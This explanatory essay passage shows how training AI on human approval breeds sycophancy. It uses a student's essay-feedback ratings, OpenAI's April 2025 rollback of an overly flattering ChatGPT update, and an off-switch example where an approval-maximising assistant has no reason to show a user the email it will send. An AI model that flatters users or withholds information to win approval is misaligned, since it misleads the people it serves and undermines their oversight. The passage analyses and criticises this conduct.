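The difference is clearest in *sycophancy*, where a system tells people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. Suppose a student asks for comments on an essay that contains an error she hasn't noticed. She wants to learn, but she gives a thumbs-up to praise 90% of the time and to a correction 60%. A system that maximises approval will praise the essay. Better predictions of her ratings won't change this, because the predictions are already accurate.

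Her other ratings could reveal what she values. If, when she already knows about an error, she approves of praise only 20% of the time and of a correction 90% of the time, she probably cares about accuracy. The observer can then conclude that she would want to hear about the hidden error too. This assumes that her informed judgement should count for more than her uninformed one, which seems reasonable here, but not for someone who has asked only for encouragement.

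Some evidence suggests that training on approval produces sycophancy in practice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT because it had become too flattering and agreeable. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had made other changes at the same time, so the incident doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a wider debate about whether such training encourages systems to manipulate people or exploit errors in their judgement.

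In the off-switch problem, the robot benefits from waiting only if the person can tell a good action from a bad one. Suppose she sees only "email ready" and always approves. At odds of 16 to 1, waiting is then worth −0.24, the same as sending the email immediately. If the assistant shows her the full text, waiting is worth 0.94 again. An assistant that maximises her real reward therefore has a strong reason to show her the text, but one that maximises her approval doesn't, because she already approves every time.
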